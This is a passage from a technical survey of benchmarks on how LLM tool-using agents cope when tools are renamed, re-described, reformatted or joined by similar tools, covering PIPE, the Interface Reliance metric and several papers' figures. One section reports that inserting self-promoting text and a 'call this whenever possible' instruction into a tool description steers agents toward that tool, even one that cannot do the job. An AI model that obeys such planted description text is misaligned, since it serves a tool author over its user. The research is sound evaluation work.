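*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) removes far more than names. Its simulated computer system has 28 tools with random identifiers, generic parameter names, scrambled labels in the results and no descriptions, so a model can learn what a tool does only by trying it. When the identifiers stayed fixed, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed all 20 episodes of five tasks, as they had with ordinary names, but they needed 81 to 116 actions per episode instead of about 25. GPT-5.4 went from 20 completed episodes to two, and the average completion rate of 15 models fell from 93% to 32%. Some models can therefore work out what an unnamed tool does by trying it, which is practical when a wrong call is harmless, as it was here, but much less so when a wrong call sends a payment.

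### Earlier benchmarks

Two benchmarks introduced tests in which tools are renamed but behave as before. *RoTBench* (2024) corrupts the names of tools and parameters at several levels, from misspellings through random strings to names shuffled among the tools. *ToolSandbox* (2024) gives a tool a less informative name, so the model must infer its purpose from its description. Whenever it does this, it also adds three unneeded tools.

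Later reruns of *RoTBench* differ on which corruption is worst. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.1% with clean names, 48.6% at the level that includes shuffled names and 31.9% at the level that includes random strings. The paper's explanation is that shuffled names still look like real ones. Tajdini and colleagues found the reverse order for Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 53.3% with clean names, 38.1% at the random-string level and 32.9% at the shuffled-name level, though the last two figures are within each other's margin of error.

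Neither rerun isolates the effect of tool names, because each level of *RoTBench* also includes questions in which only the parameters change. The shuffled level even adds new required parameters to some tools. Tajdini and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing neutral tool names on the uncorrupted lists, where Qwen3.5-4B's score dropped from 53.3% to 42.9%. That is a much larger drop than the same model had on BFCL, but the test had only 105 questions.

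### Larger and more recent models

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested renaming on much stronger models than the seven-billion-parameter one from 2024, which might have been too weak to cope with new names. They took about 1,000 single-turn questions from BFCL and Seal-Tools, another collection of tool calls, and renamed only the correct tool for each question. The new name could not share any content words with the old one, and the description stayed the same. For example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`, and `currency_conversion.get_rate` became `fx_historical_lookup`. Many of the new names are vaguer than the originals, so the test falls between the sandbox's synonyms and its random identifiers.

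The table shows how often each model called a wrong or nonexistent tool. The last column gives retained accuracy for tool choice alone.

| Model | Wrong tool, original name | Wrong tool, new name | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 84% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.4% | 47.5% | 65% |
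| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.7% | 50.4% | 64% |

The four larger models coped better than the two small ones, but renaming a single tool still raised their rate of wrong choices by 16 to 23 points. These losses are not directly comparable with those in the sandbox, because every question here needed the renamed tool and many sandbox questions did not.

Qi and colleagues also ran the larger models without the extended reasoning they can do before answering. Each question allowed only one turn, so a model that called a nonexistent tool could not read the error message and try again, as it might in use. The results are thus better evidence of what the models try first than of how often a complete agent would fail.

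Qi and colleagues then measured how strong that inclination is. They gave six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a request without any list of tools and sampled ten calls. The strength of a model's preference on request *q* is the share of the ten calls that used the most common name:

S(q) = max_t (1/10) Σⱼ 1[t_j = t]

Here *t_j* is the tool named in the *j*-th call, and the bracket equals 1 when that tool is *t* and 0 otherwise. If seven of the ten calls name `send_email`, then S is 0.7. The models' averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, so they often gave the same name across calls before seeing which tools were available.

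The researchers next replaced the preferred tool with an equivalent that had a different name and a reworded description. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model chose wrongly on 11.2% of requests in the fifth with the weakest preferences and 63.2% in the fifth with the strongest. When the list did contain the preferred tool, its error rate stayed between 2% and 4% in every group, so the requests with strong preferences were not simply harder. The other five models showed the same pattern. Because the descriptions changed too, the name may not account for the whole effect, but the pattern suggests that renaming a tool does more damage the more strongly the model favors the old name, which could explain why some renamings are harmless.

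These losses are hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen3.5-4B, which lost only two points with neutral labels on similar questions. Extended reasoning may explain some of the difference, since Tajdini and colleagues left it on for that model. It can't explain all of it, because Qwen2.5-3B, which has no built-in reasoning mode, also lost only about two points.

A more likely cause is that Tajdini and colleagues renamed every tool, while Qi and colleagues renamed only the correct one. In the currency example, `fx_historical_lookup` was listed beside `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate`, a tool for a different job whose name closely resembles the one the model expected. When every tool has a neutral label, no wrong tool has such a name. If this explanation is right, an update that renames one tool in a familiar set is riskier than one that renames them all. Comparing the two ways of renaming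 on the same questions and the same model would test this.

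## Measuring whether an agent knows a tool or only its name

An agent's score on familiar tools does not show whether it chose them by description or by name. Suppose a user of the Beijing sandbox asks which place has a certain phone number. One agent compares the request with the tool descriptions and finds that `caller_id_lookup` fits. Another has learned to associate such requests with the name `caller_id_lookup` and ignores the description. Both agents make the same call and earn the same score.

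Asking more questions doesn't help while the interface stays the same. Let *I* be the training interface, π_read the policy of an agent that relies on descriptions, and π_name the policy of one that relies on names. If

π_read(a | I, h) = π_name(a | I, h)

for every action *a* and every history *h* that can arise, then any benchmark that uses *I* gives both agents the same expected score. Statisticians call this an identification problem: two explanations predict the same data, so more data of that kind cannot separate them. Nor does training favour the better policy, as Tajdini and colleagues point out, because both earn the same reward. An experimenter who wants to separate them has to run the tasks on some other interface, where the two policies lead to different calls.

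### How PIPE works

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). A small program runs between the agent and its environment. It gives each action a new name in the agent's instructions and in the observations that follow. When the agent calls an action by its new name, the program translates the call back and passes it to the unchanged environment. If the agent uses an old name, the program returns an error. The tasks, the effects of each action and the scoring stay the same.

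Each environment has two renamed versions. One uses synonyms, such as `find` for `search`. Several reviewers checked that these were equivalent to the original names. The other uses meaningless symbols, such as `z1` and `z2`, but keeps the descriptions of what the actions do. A large gap between the original score and the two new ones suggests that the agent relied on the old names.

Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments from two public collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. The collections share WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent looks for a product that meets a user's requirements, and ALFWorld, a household described in text. Other researchers had already produced the AgentLM models by applying SFT to Llama 2, a 2023 model family, using trajectories from AgentBench. For AgentGym, Gu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 and two Gemma3 models themselves and tested each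 one before and after training.

The renaming sometimes garbled the instructions. In TextCraft, a crafting game, the program also replaced action names where they were used as ordinary words, so the agent read that it could "z1 an object" from "the z2 or the environment". Agents may score lower only because this text is harder to read, so untrained models are again a useful control.

### Collapse in one agent, a small loss in another

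The largest losses are in the AgentLM models. On WebShop, the 13-billion-parameter version (labelled 14B in one of the paper's tables) fell from 61.2 points to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. On Database, where the agent answers questions by writing database queries, the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and 13.3 with symbols.

Larger models did not cope better on Database. The two smaller AgentLM models lost nothing, and the 7-billion-parameter one improved from 24 to 31.7 and 27. The new names in this environment are also labels in the reply format rather than tool names in the usual sense, with `Operation` becoming `Execute` and `Answer` becoming `Reply`. They resemble the changed keyword in the Beijing sandbox, which hardly mattered.

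The AgentBench results include no scores for Llama 2 without the training, so they can't show how much of these losses the training caused. The AgentGym results can, because they include Qwen3-8B's scores before and after training, which are in the table.

| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.3 → 80.4 | 14.6 → 84.7 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 59.5 |
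| ALFWorld | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |

On WebShop, training added 76 points with the original names, 67 with synonyms and 70 with symbols, so most of what the model learned there did not depend on the names. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory with 26 commands, training added 26 points with the original names, but less than half of that gain remained with either synonyms or symbols. The result was worst in ALFWorld, where training added five points with the original names, but the trained model scored 10 to 15 points lower than the untrained one with new names. Tests with only the original names would show a gain in all three environments.

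It is not clear why renaming ruined AgentLM's performance on WebShop but barely affected Qwen3-8B's. The different synonyms (`query` and `select` for AgentLM, `find` and `press` for Qwen3-8B) are unlikely to be the reason, since `find` and `press` also ruined AgentLM-7B's performance when Tajdini and colleagues repeated the test. A more plausible reason is the amount of WebShop training data, which was 351 trajectories for AgentLM and 3,930 for Qwen3-8B. However, the models are also about two years apart, and no experiment varied the data and the model separately.

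### GPT-5-mini and the limits of the score gap

Gu and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model from 2025 that they had not trained on these trajectories. New names barely changed its score on Database (59 points with the original names, 58 and 58.7 with the new ones) and raised it in SciWorld (from 62.4 to 75.3 and 68). In AgentBench's version of WebShop, its score fell slightly with synonyms, from 36.2 to 34.2, but dropped to 1.25 with symbols. In AgentGym's version, it fell from 21.9 to about 7 with either synonyms or symbols.

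In the last result, GPT-5-mini's score fell even though it never called the old names, `search` and `click`. The new names may have given the model less information, or the altered page text may have confused it. A score gap therefore shows that something about the interface mattered, but researchers have to check the calls to find out whether the agent was still using memorised names.

Small test sets add noise. GPT-5-mini also fell from 60 to 50 and 45 on AgentBench's ALFWorld, but every score in that environment is a multiple of five, which suggests it has 20 tasks. If so, each task counts for five points. Two of the AgentGym environments have 20 tasks and two have 25.

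The February version of *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* concluded that SFT on trajectories "substantially amplifies" reliance on the interface, while models without such training "remain largely stable". The results better support the conference abstract, which says only that such training can have this effect, that agents trained this way degraded sharply in several environments, and that other agents were often more stable.

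### Calls to names that no longer work

In two of the transcripts, the agent kept using an action's old name after an error message gave the new one, and changed only the object of the action. One agent, in WebShop, had to find a men's dress shirt, and its instructions listed `find` and `press` as the only valid actions. It wrote `click[delft]` to choose an option, and the environment replied that `click` was invalid and that it should use `press`. The agent then wrote `click[xx-large]` and got the same reply. An ALFWorld agent made the same mistake with `go to`, which had been renamed `navigate to`. After the error, it tried a different piece of furniture, still with `go to`.

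Gu and colleagues counted calls to old tool names in every AgentGym environment. In SciWorld, the trained Gemma3-4B made an average of 13 such calls per task when the new names were synonyms and 14 when they were symbols. The trained Qwen3-8B made about four and seven. The untrained versions of both models made almost none.

On WebShop, synonyms led to far more of these calls than symbols did. The trained Gemma3-4B made four per task with `find` and `press` but only 0.09 with `z1` and `z2`. Its score fell from 85.8 to 50.6 with the synonyms and to 75 with the symbols. A word close in meaning to `click` may prompt the model to write `click`, whereas `z2` has no similar meaning to cause that confusion. Tajdini and colleagues likewise found that neutral labels harmed AgentLM-7B less than synonyms did. The pattern does not hold in the SciWorld figures, though.

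In one environment, SQLGym, untrained models (those with no training on these trajectories) also kept using an old name. The agent submits a database query as a block of code, and only the label that opens the block is renamed, from `sql` to `query`. The untrained Gemma3-4B still used `sql` about seven times per task. Programmers across the internet write `sql` in this position, so a model can pick up the habit from ordinary text before anyone trains it as an agent.

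A count of obsolete names would miss failures that don't involve any. In a published Database transcript, the agent had to find the total number of medals won by the United States. It never queried the table. It gave the column heading "Total" as its answer, then made up more questions about medals and answered those with column headings too.

### Interface Reliance

An agent that keeps using an old name after an error may be unable to use the new one, or may just strongly prefer the old one. To measure preference alone, Gu and colleagues listed the original name and its synonym as equivalent in the instructions and let the agent use either. They ran every task twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first, so that any tendency to pick the first name listed would cancel out.

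They summarised the results in a measure called Interface Reliance (IR). For task *k*, let n_ori be the number of times the agent used original names and n_syn the number of times it used synonyms. Over *K* tasks,

IR = exp[ (1/K) Σₖ log( (n_ori⁽ᵏ⁾ + α) / (n_syn⁽ᵏ⁾ + α) ) ]

This is the geometric mean of the ratios of old-name to new-name use. The constant α, set to 1 in the main results, prevents division by zero. A mean of 1 indicates no overall preference, and a higher mean indicates that the agent favoured the old names.

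Suppose an agent uses old names nine times and new names once in one task, then uses old and new names three times each in another. With α = 1, the ratios are 10/2 = 5 and 4/4 = 1, so IR is √(5 × 1), or about 2.24. The geometric mean lets equal and opposite preferences cancel out. If the agent had used old names once and new names nine times in the second task, that ratio would be 1/5 and IR would be 1. An ordinary average of 5 and 1/5 would be 2.6, which would look like an overall preference for old names. Such lopsided counts are common because agents tend to stick with the name they use first in a task.

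The highest value that Gu and colleagues report with α = 1 is 15.5, for AgentLM-13B on ALFWorld, but it needs careful interpretation.

The alternatives in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld are the labels that the agent puts before its reasoning and its chosen action, either `THOUGHT` and `ACTION` or `THINK` and `MOVE`. No tools are renamed, so the figure measures the agent's dependence on a reply format.

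IR also depends on task length. If an agent writes the old labels *n* times in each task and never writes the new ones, IR is (n + α)/α, which grows with *n*. With *n* = 14.5, the formula gives 30, 15.5 and 8.25 for α = 0.5, 1 and 2, close to AgentLM-13B's published values of 29.8, 15.5 and 8.3. So AgentLM-13B almost certainly used the old labels nearly all the time. A longer task would have produced a higher IR with the same preference, so IR values from environments with different task lengths are not directly comparable.

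For real action names, the highest value with α = 1 is 7.69, for the trained Gemma3-4B in SciWorld. The untrained model is again the right baseline, because models already favor some names before this training. The untrained Gemma3-12B scored 0.22 in SciWorld, a clear preference for the synonyms, and scored 4.20 after training. GPT-3.5-turbo, without any of this training, scored 2.72 in an environment where `exec` was the alternative to `bash`.

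### Preferring an old name and needing it

One would expect an agent that falls apart without its old names to prefer them strongly when it has the choice. AgentLM-13B does not fit this expectation in either direction:

| Environment | IR | Score with original names | Score with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1.00 | 61.2 | 4.4 |
| ALFWorld | 15.5 | 40 | 30 |

On ALFWorld, the agent almost always chose the old labels, yet it kept three-quarters of its score when it had to use synonyms. With symbols, it scored zero. On WebShop, it showed no preference but lost nearly all of its score when it had to use new labels. Preferring an old name is evidently different from depending on it, and a low IR does not guarantee that an agent will cope when its tools are renamed.

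The WebShop result is still odd, because an agent that used the new names half the time when it had a choice should complete some tasks when it has only those names. Three explanations could account for this. The agent may have used whichever names came first in the prompt, so that its choices cancelled out over the two runs. It may have used old names throughout some tasks and new names throughout others, and succeeded mainly with the old names. Or the double list of names may have confused it so much that it made hardly any valid calls, since a task with no calls of either kind has a ratio of exactly 1. IR stayed at 1.00 for all three values of α, which is compatible with each explanation. Gu and colleagues publish neither the raw counts nor the agent's scores when both names worked. The scores would be more informative, because a score close to 61 would mean that keeping the old names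 valid was enough to restore the agent's performance.

### How reliance changes during training

Gu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over the AgentInstruct trajectories, AgentLM's training data, and tested it after each pass. On Database, early training raised the model's score with the original names but lowered its scores with the new ones, and IR rose. With more training, the scores with the new names recovered and IR fell slightly. In the Beijing sandbox, the score with the most harmful inserted name similarly dipped and then partly recovered.

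The recovery was weaker in OperatingSystem, where the agent runs shell commands, and was mostly limited to the symbols. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the habit is harder to overcome when names lose their meaning. That seems backwards, since the model recovered mostly on the symbols, which are the names without meaning.

There was no such recovery in SciWorld. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-4B scored well below their original level on renamed commands through all eight passes, and their IR stayed high. Longer training therefore does not always fix the problem. Stopping early is also risky, because a developer who picks a version of the model by its score on the original names may pick one from the stage when it depends on those names most. The AgentGym models described above had only one pass over their data, so more passes might have reduced some of their score losses.

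Gu and colleagues propose that environments differ because an agent learns what its tools mean when it has few of them and plenty of practice, but relies on their names when it has to learn many at once. SciWorld, with 26 commands, and SQLGym, with one action and 3,000 trajectories, fit this explanation well, but other environments don't. Weather has 19 tools and only 311 trajectories, yet trained agents made almost no calls to its old names. Many of its synonyms differ little from the originals (`get_snow_forecast` became `fetch_snow_forecast`), which may have made them easy to adopt. AgentBench's WebShop has just two actions, yet it had the worst collapse of all.

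### What developers advise for current models

Developers of commercial models have not published PIPE-style comparisons, but their guidance shows where they expect familiarity to matter. Anthropic recommends its own trained-in schemas for common operations. OpenAI's guide to its coding model, *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, strongly recommends the company's exact version of `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool, because the model trained on that format. According to the guide, a custom tool that wraps a terminal command works best when its name, arguments and output stay close to those of the command. Other custom tools can work, but need "more tuning and experimentation". The guide also suggests making the results of a custom search tool look different from those of a familiar one, so that the model does not revert to the way it used the familiar tool.

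The developer does not supply an input schema for `apply_patch`. OpenAI's *Apply Patch* explains that the model already knows how to construct the operations. The tool is designed to rely on a memorised interface, and this is harmless as long as OpenAI keeps the format fixed.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro preview* describes a separate version of the model for developers who combine `bash`, the standard command-line tool, with their own tools. This version is better at prioritizing the developer's tools, such as `view_file`, but its quality may vary on work that doesn't involve them. The existence of a separate version suggests that the ordinary one used `bash` more often than some developers wanted.

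Cursor, whose coding agent runs on several developers' models, gives each model the file-editing format it was trained to use. According to Heule and Katz of Cursor, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace one string with another. Without giving figures, they write that either model can use either format, but an unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning and leads to more mistakes. When a user switches models in the middle of a conversation, the history contains calls to tools that the new model doesn't have, so Cursor adds instructions telling it not to copy them.

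None of this isolates the effect of a name. Writing a patch is a different skill from replacing a string, and a model may be better at one because it had more training on it. The advice also dates quickly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the guide to the company's newer models, does not mention keeping to the names or formats used in training, although *GPT-6 Astra* still lists `apply_patch` among the supported tools. The newer models may be less sensitive to names and formats, or the guide may just cover other matters.

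*Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) suggests that newer models can be worse in this respect. Ronacher examined failures in Pi, a coding agent whose editing tool takes a list of edits, each with the fields `oldText` and `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields such as `requireUnique`, which made Pi reject the call. Older Claude models did not, and neither did the OpenAI coding models Ronacher tried. In the calls Ronacher inspected, the text of the edit itself was correct.

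Ronacher hypothesises that Anthropic trained the newer models with Claude Code, its coding agent, or something close to it. Claude Code's editing tool takes a flat pair of old and new strings plus one optional field, and the software silently drops fields it doesn't recognise, so the model would not be penalised in training for adding an extra one. This is plausible, but Ronacher had no access to Anthropic's training. The failure also depended heavily on context. It never occurred with a fresh, single request, and the rate of about 20% comes from continuing one user's session with Opus 4.8. If the hypothesis is right, the habit differs from the one that PIPE measures, because the models used Pi's field names correctly and carried over only the habit of adding one more field.

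## Reworded descriptions, renamed parameters and added tools

A developer may rewrite a tool's description or rename a parameter without changing the tool's name or function, and another developer may add a similar tool to the list. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* tested these changes one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. It used 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, in which the model had to work out what call to make from a conversation among several people.

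The edits to descriptions and parameters were those described earlier, and the added tool was a "distractor" whose description overlapped with the correct one's.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 76.0% | 74.7% | 4 |
| Parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 2 |
| One added tool | 75.7% | 71.0% | 14 |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% | 15 |

The score with unchanged tools varied by a point between runs, so the 0.7-point loss from the parameter changes may be noise. The 4.7-point loss from the added tool is less likely to be noise, and it accounts for nearly all of the 5.0-point loss from the three changes together.

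Each task originally came with a single tool, so the model only had to fill in a call. When a second tool was added, the model also had to choose between two overlapping descriptions, which is the paper's explanation for the larger loss.

The errors only partly fit this explanation. In the main run, which combined all three changes, the model failed 22 tasks that it had solved before. In 20 of these, the call failed the paper's automatic check for missing names and fields, which a complete call to the wrong tool would have passed. The other two calls contained wrong values. The model therefore rarely, if ever, made a well-formed call to the distractor, and more often produced an incomplete call, in many cases without any tool name.

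The test is also weak evidence of how descriptions affect tool choice, because a misleading description can't send a model to the wrong tool when only one tool is available. Only the combined run put edited descriptions next to a second tool. Even there, the experimenters appear to have edited the correct tool's description, so any marketing language would have favoured the right choice. The changes were mild, and this breakdown covers only one model.

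A harsher test used 200 BFCL tasks, half of them from categories that already list several tools, with more kinds of edit and three distractors. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, fell from 86.5% to 84.0%, a net loss of five tasks. On the same set, Qwen3.5-9B failed 45 tasks that it had solved with the original interface, the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B failed 38 and Llama-4-Scout failed 11. These three counts don't subtract any tasks that the models solved only with the changed interface, so they somewhat overstate the difference from GPT-4o-mini.

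### Added tools that resemble the right one

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested function calling after adding related tools to the tool list. They took 200 single-turn BFCL questions, had one LLM write related but different requests, and had another define tools for those requests. For example, they added a tool for career points to the list for a question about the most points scored by one player in an NBA game. After they filtered out duplicates of the original tools, the lists averaged 5.6 tools, up from 2.7.

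All nine models lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B lost the least, going from 97.5% to 96.5%, and Granite3.1-8B the most, from 94.5% to 87.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 91.5% to 89.0%. GPT-4o-mini lost 5.5 points, more than twice its loss in the test above, even though that test also changed descriptions and parameters. A likely reason is that the tools added here were more similar to the right one, but the difference between the two losses is only six tasks in 200.

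Depending on the model, 23% to 56% of the new failures came from choosing the wrong function. When asked for Manchester United's ranking in the Premier League, one agent called a tool that returns the whole league table instead of one that accepts a club's name. In another 23% to 71%, the model chose the right function but gave it wrong parameter values. These percentages are based on few failures, but adding a tool can evidently cause errors even when the model still chooses the right function.

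The similarity of added tools seems to matter more than their number. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can use information from earlier conversations, varied both in tests of Qwen2.5 models. The models chose the right tool 94.5% of the time when it was the only one listed. Adding four random tools lowered this to 93.5%, while adding one similar tool lowered it to 78.0% and adding four similar tools lowered it to 69.75%. The benchmark's requests deliberately omit details (e.g. "that flight"), which could make similar tools unusually hard to tell apart.

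*ToolMATH*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), turns the steps of solved mathematics problems into tools. Adding five tools from the same area of mathematics barely changed the scores of newer models. Claude 4.6 fell from 98.4% to 97.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 99.2% to 99.0%, and GPT-5 stayed at 99.2%. These scores don't measure how well the models choose among tools they need, because the models could solve the problems unaided. All three still scored between 97.8% and 99.0% when the researchers removed the right tools, and GPT-5 called a tool in only about 4% of tasks when it had nothing but the right ones.

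Anthropic's experience suggests that recent models still have trouble with long lists of tools. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* says the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and using the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* warns that Claude's choices become significantly less accurate beyond 30 to 50 tools. In Anthropic's internal tests, letting the model search for tools as needed, instead of loading every definition at the start, raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model evidently did better with the full list. Anthropic does not describe the tests, and some of the gain may come from the much shorter prompt.

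### Missing and improved descriptions

How much a model needs a description depends partly on what the names already reveal. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, had GPT-4 write complete documentation for the tools in 212 tasks, then removed parts of it. Without any descriptions, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 64.9% to 62.4% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 62.0% to 56.9%. The researchers suggest that the models inferred what the tools did from the tool and parameter names. Conversely, Tajdini and colleagues found that descriptions made up for most of the loss caused by neutral names.

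For eight of the nine models, removing the parameter descriptions lowered scores more than removing the descriptions of what the tools do. For GPT-4o the reverse was true, by 0.3 points. Many of these differences are small for a test of 212 tasks. Because the documentation was incomplete rather than false, the test doesn't show how misleading descriptions affect the models.

Rewording a tool's description can help even when the tool itself stays the same. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, give the example of a tool that looks up when a scientific work appeared. When asked about Newton's law of gravitation, an agent passed "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title. With a new description that specified the full title, the agent passed *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, and the lookup worked.

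Guo and colleagues trained a model to write such descriptions from a tool's existing definition. The new descriptions raised GPT-4.1's success rate on multi-step requests from 33.5% to 44.6%. In a separate test with lists of more than 150 tools, they reduced the loss of accuracy caused by the longer list by 29%. They also add limits and formats that the old descriptions left out, so these gains come from added information as well as style.

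### A change of format

Developers can also change the notation without changing the wording. Tool definitions, calls and results normally use JSON, a format full of quotation marks and brackets. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) replaced JSON with two compact notations, TOON and TRON, on four benchmarks. They tested four open models with 17 to 32 billion active parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

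The effect varied widely. When Mistral-Small-24B read definitions in TOON but still wrote its calls in JSON, its accuracy fell from 89% to 53% on part of BFCL but rose by 13 points on another benchmark. Averaged over the four benchmarks, Qwen3-32B did as well with TOON as with JSON when it reasoned before answering, but scored 8 points lower with TOON when it did not.

Writing the new notations was harder than reading them. On tasks that required several calls at once, accuracy fell to almost zero for most combinations of model and notation, even though the prompts explained the notation and gave an example. But in the Beijing sandbox, changing the keyword `args` to `arguments` did almost no harm. Replacing one word in a familiar structure is evidently much easier for a model than producing a new one.

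*Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports that models perform better when they request tools in ordinary language rather than a rigid format. Its method also separates choosing a tool from answering the user, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

### Descriptions in competition

A description's effect is clearest when two tools do the same job. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of one tool, with a 1 or a 2 at the end of the name, and edited one copy's description. They used 258 BFCL questions and ran each with the tools in both orders. One edit added a sentence with a claim that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and an instruction to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and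 8.5%.

Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than 11 to 1 for both models, while a more professional or casual tone made little difference. The share of questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly with either copy stayed near 80% throughout, so a benchmark that scores only answers would not detect the shift.

A simple model of choice shows why the same sentence can have a large effect or none. Suppose each tool *i* has a score *s_i* for how well it seems to fit the request, and the agent chooses it with probability

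p_i = exp(s_i) / Σⱼ exp(s_j)

With one tool on the list, this probability is 1 whatever the score. With two, it depends only on the gap between their scores. GPT-4.1's preference of about 7.5 to 1 corresponds to adding 2 to the edited copy's score, since e² is about 7.4. If two tools are tied, adding 2 points to one raises its chance from 50% to 88%. If the right tool is 5 points ahead, adding 2 points to the other lowers the right tool's chance only from 99.3% to 95.3%.

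Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found a similar pattern in two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, which had to choose between two tools for each request. When the tools were otherwise equivalent, praise with no checkable claim, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini.

Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when its description praised it. But when a tool fell short on a numeric limit, such as a 5 MB cap for a 300 MB file, praise raised nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. The preferred tool could not do the job in these cases, unlike in Faghih and colleagues' test. Wang split the results by type of limit after seeing the data, and mini's figures cover only two applications, so the contrast needs a fresh test.

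Even the order of the list can decide which of two similar tools a model picks. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two copies of a tool with identical descriptions, and it correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Nano and mini also strongly favoured the first tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only 21% of the time in an exploratory test. Nano's preference disappeared when one of the tools had the wrong coverage.

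A change can therefore be cosmetic by the translation test, which depends only on the change itself, and still affect an agent's behavior, which also depends on the other tools on the list. New wording is unlikely to redirect calls from a tool with no close rival, but it can redirect most of them when a near-equivalent is available. *BiasBusters* (2025) likewise found, with five interchangeable tools for detecting sentiment in text, that models' preferences depended more on which tools were on the list than on how many there were.

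A developer who tests a new description on a single tool, as in the DICE-BENCH experiment, can therefore wrongly conclude that the wording is harmless. The result may also stop holding if another server later adds a similar tool, because the wording can then determine which of the two the agent calls.

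## Familiar tools whose behaviour has changed

An agent that calls a renamed tool by its old name gets an error, but if a developer keeps the name and changes what the tool does, the old call still works. It returns a result in the usual format, which the agent can pass to the next tool or to the user with no sign that anything is wrong. After a renaming, the agent should carry on as before under the new name, but after a change in behaviour it has to stop relying on the familiar name to know what the tool does.

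### A familiar tool that no longer does its old job

Lv and colleagues tested two changes of this kind in the Beijing sandbox, and stated both in the tools' descriptions. In the first, they kept a familiar tool but rewrote its description to rule out the old use. For example, they described `search_map_coordinates` as a connection test that returned only fixed coordinates for the Eiffel Tower. They then added a tool that did the old job under the name `lookup_location_latlong`, the synonym from their renaming test.

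The renaming test is therefore a control. The right tool has the same unfamiliar name in both tests, and the main difference is that in the other test the old tool is still on the list as a trap. The table gives final accuracy for the three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the share of all calls that went to the trap.

| Tool | Version | Renamed only | Renamed, with trap | Calls to the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
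| Distance | Untrained | 27.6% | 22.8% | 7.9% |
| | SFT | 81.6% | 51.6% | 22.0% |
| | RL | 91.4% | 68.2% | 6.4% |
| Coordinates | Untrained | 24.1% | 19.1% | 1.7% |
| | SFT | 75.5% | 57.0% | 7.6% |
| | RL | 91.7% | 73.5% | 0.14% |
| Adult price | Untrained | 30.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| | SFT | 78.5% | 40.8% | 23.4% |
| | RL | 87.7% | 64.3% | 4.8% |

With the adult-price tool, the SFT copy scored 78.5% when the tool was only renamed, but 40.8% when an obsolete tool with the old name was also listed, a loss of nearly half its correct answers. The RL copy lost 23 points and called the obsolete tool much less often. This is the sandbox's strongest evidence of symbolic anchoring, because the SFT copy could use the new name when the old one was unavailable.

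In two published transcripts, the agent had little to alert it to a problem. In one, the old distance tool was described as returning only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai. The agent mentioned this in its reasoning but still called the tool, received 300.0 and gave that as its answer. In the other, the trap was the Eiffel Tower tool, but the sandbox returned a point in Beijing. The agent reported that point as the location of the place in the question, and the coordinates alone gave it no reason for doubt.

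The SFT copy scored 82.3% on unchanged tools, but 41.5 points lower with the adult-price trap and 30.7 points lower with the distance trap. These losses are larger than the shares of price questions (34.1%) and distance questions (28.4%) in the dataset. If the test set has the same mix, the traps must also have spoiled questions that needed neither tool. The SFT copy called the old distance tool about 540 times, roughly twice for every distance question, so it may have used the tool on questions unrelated to distance.

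### What memorised names do not explain

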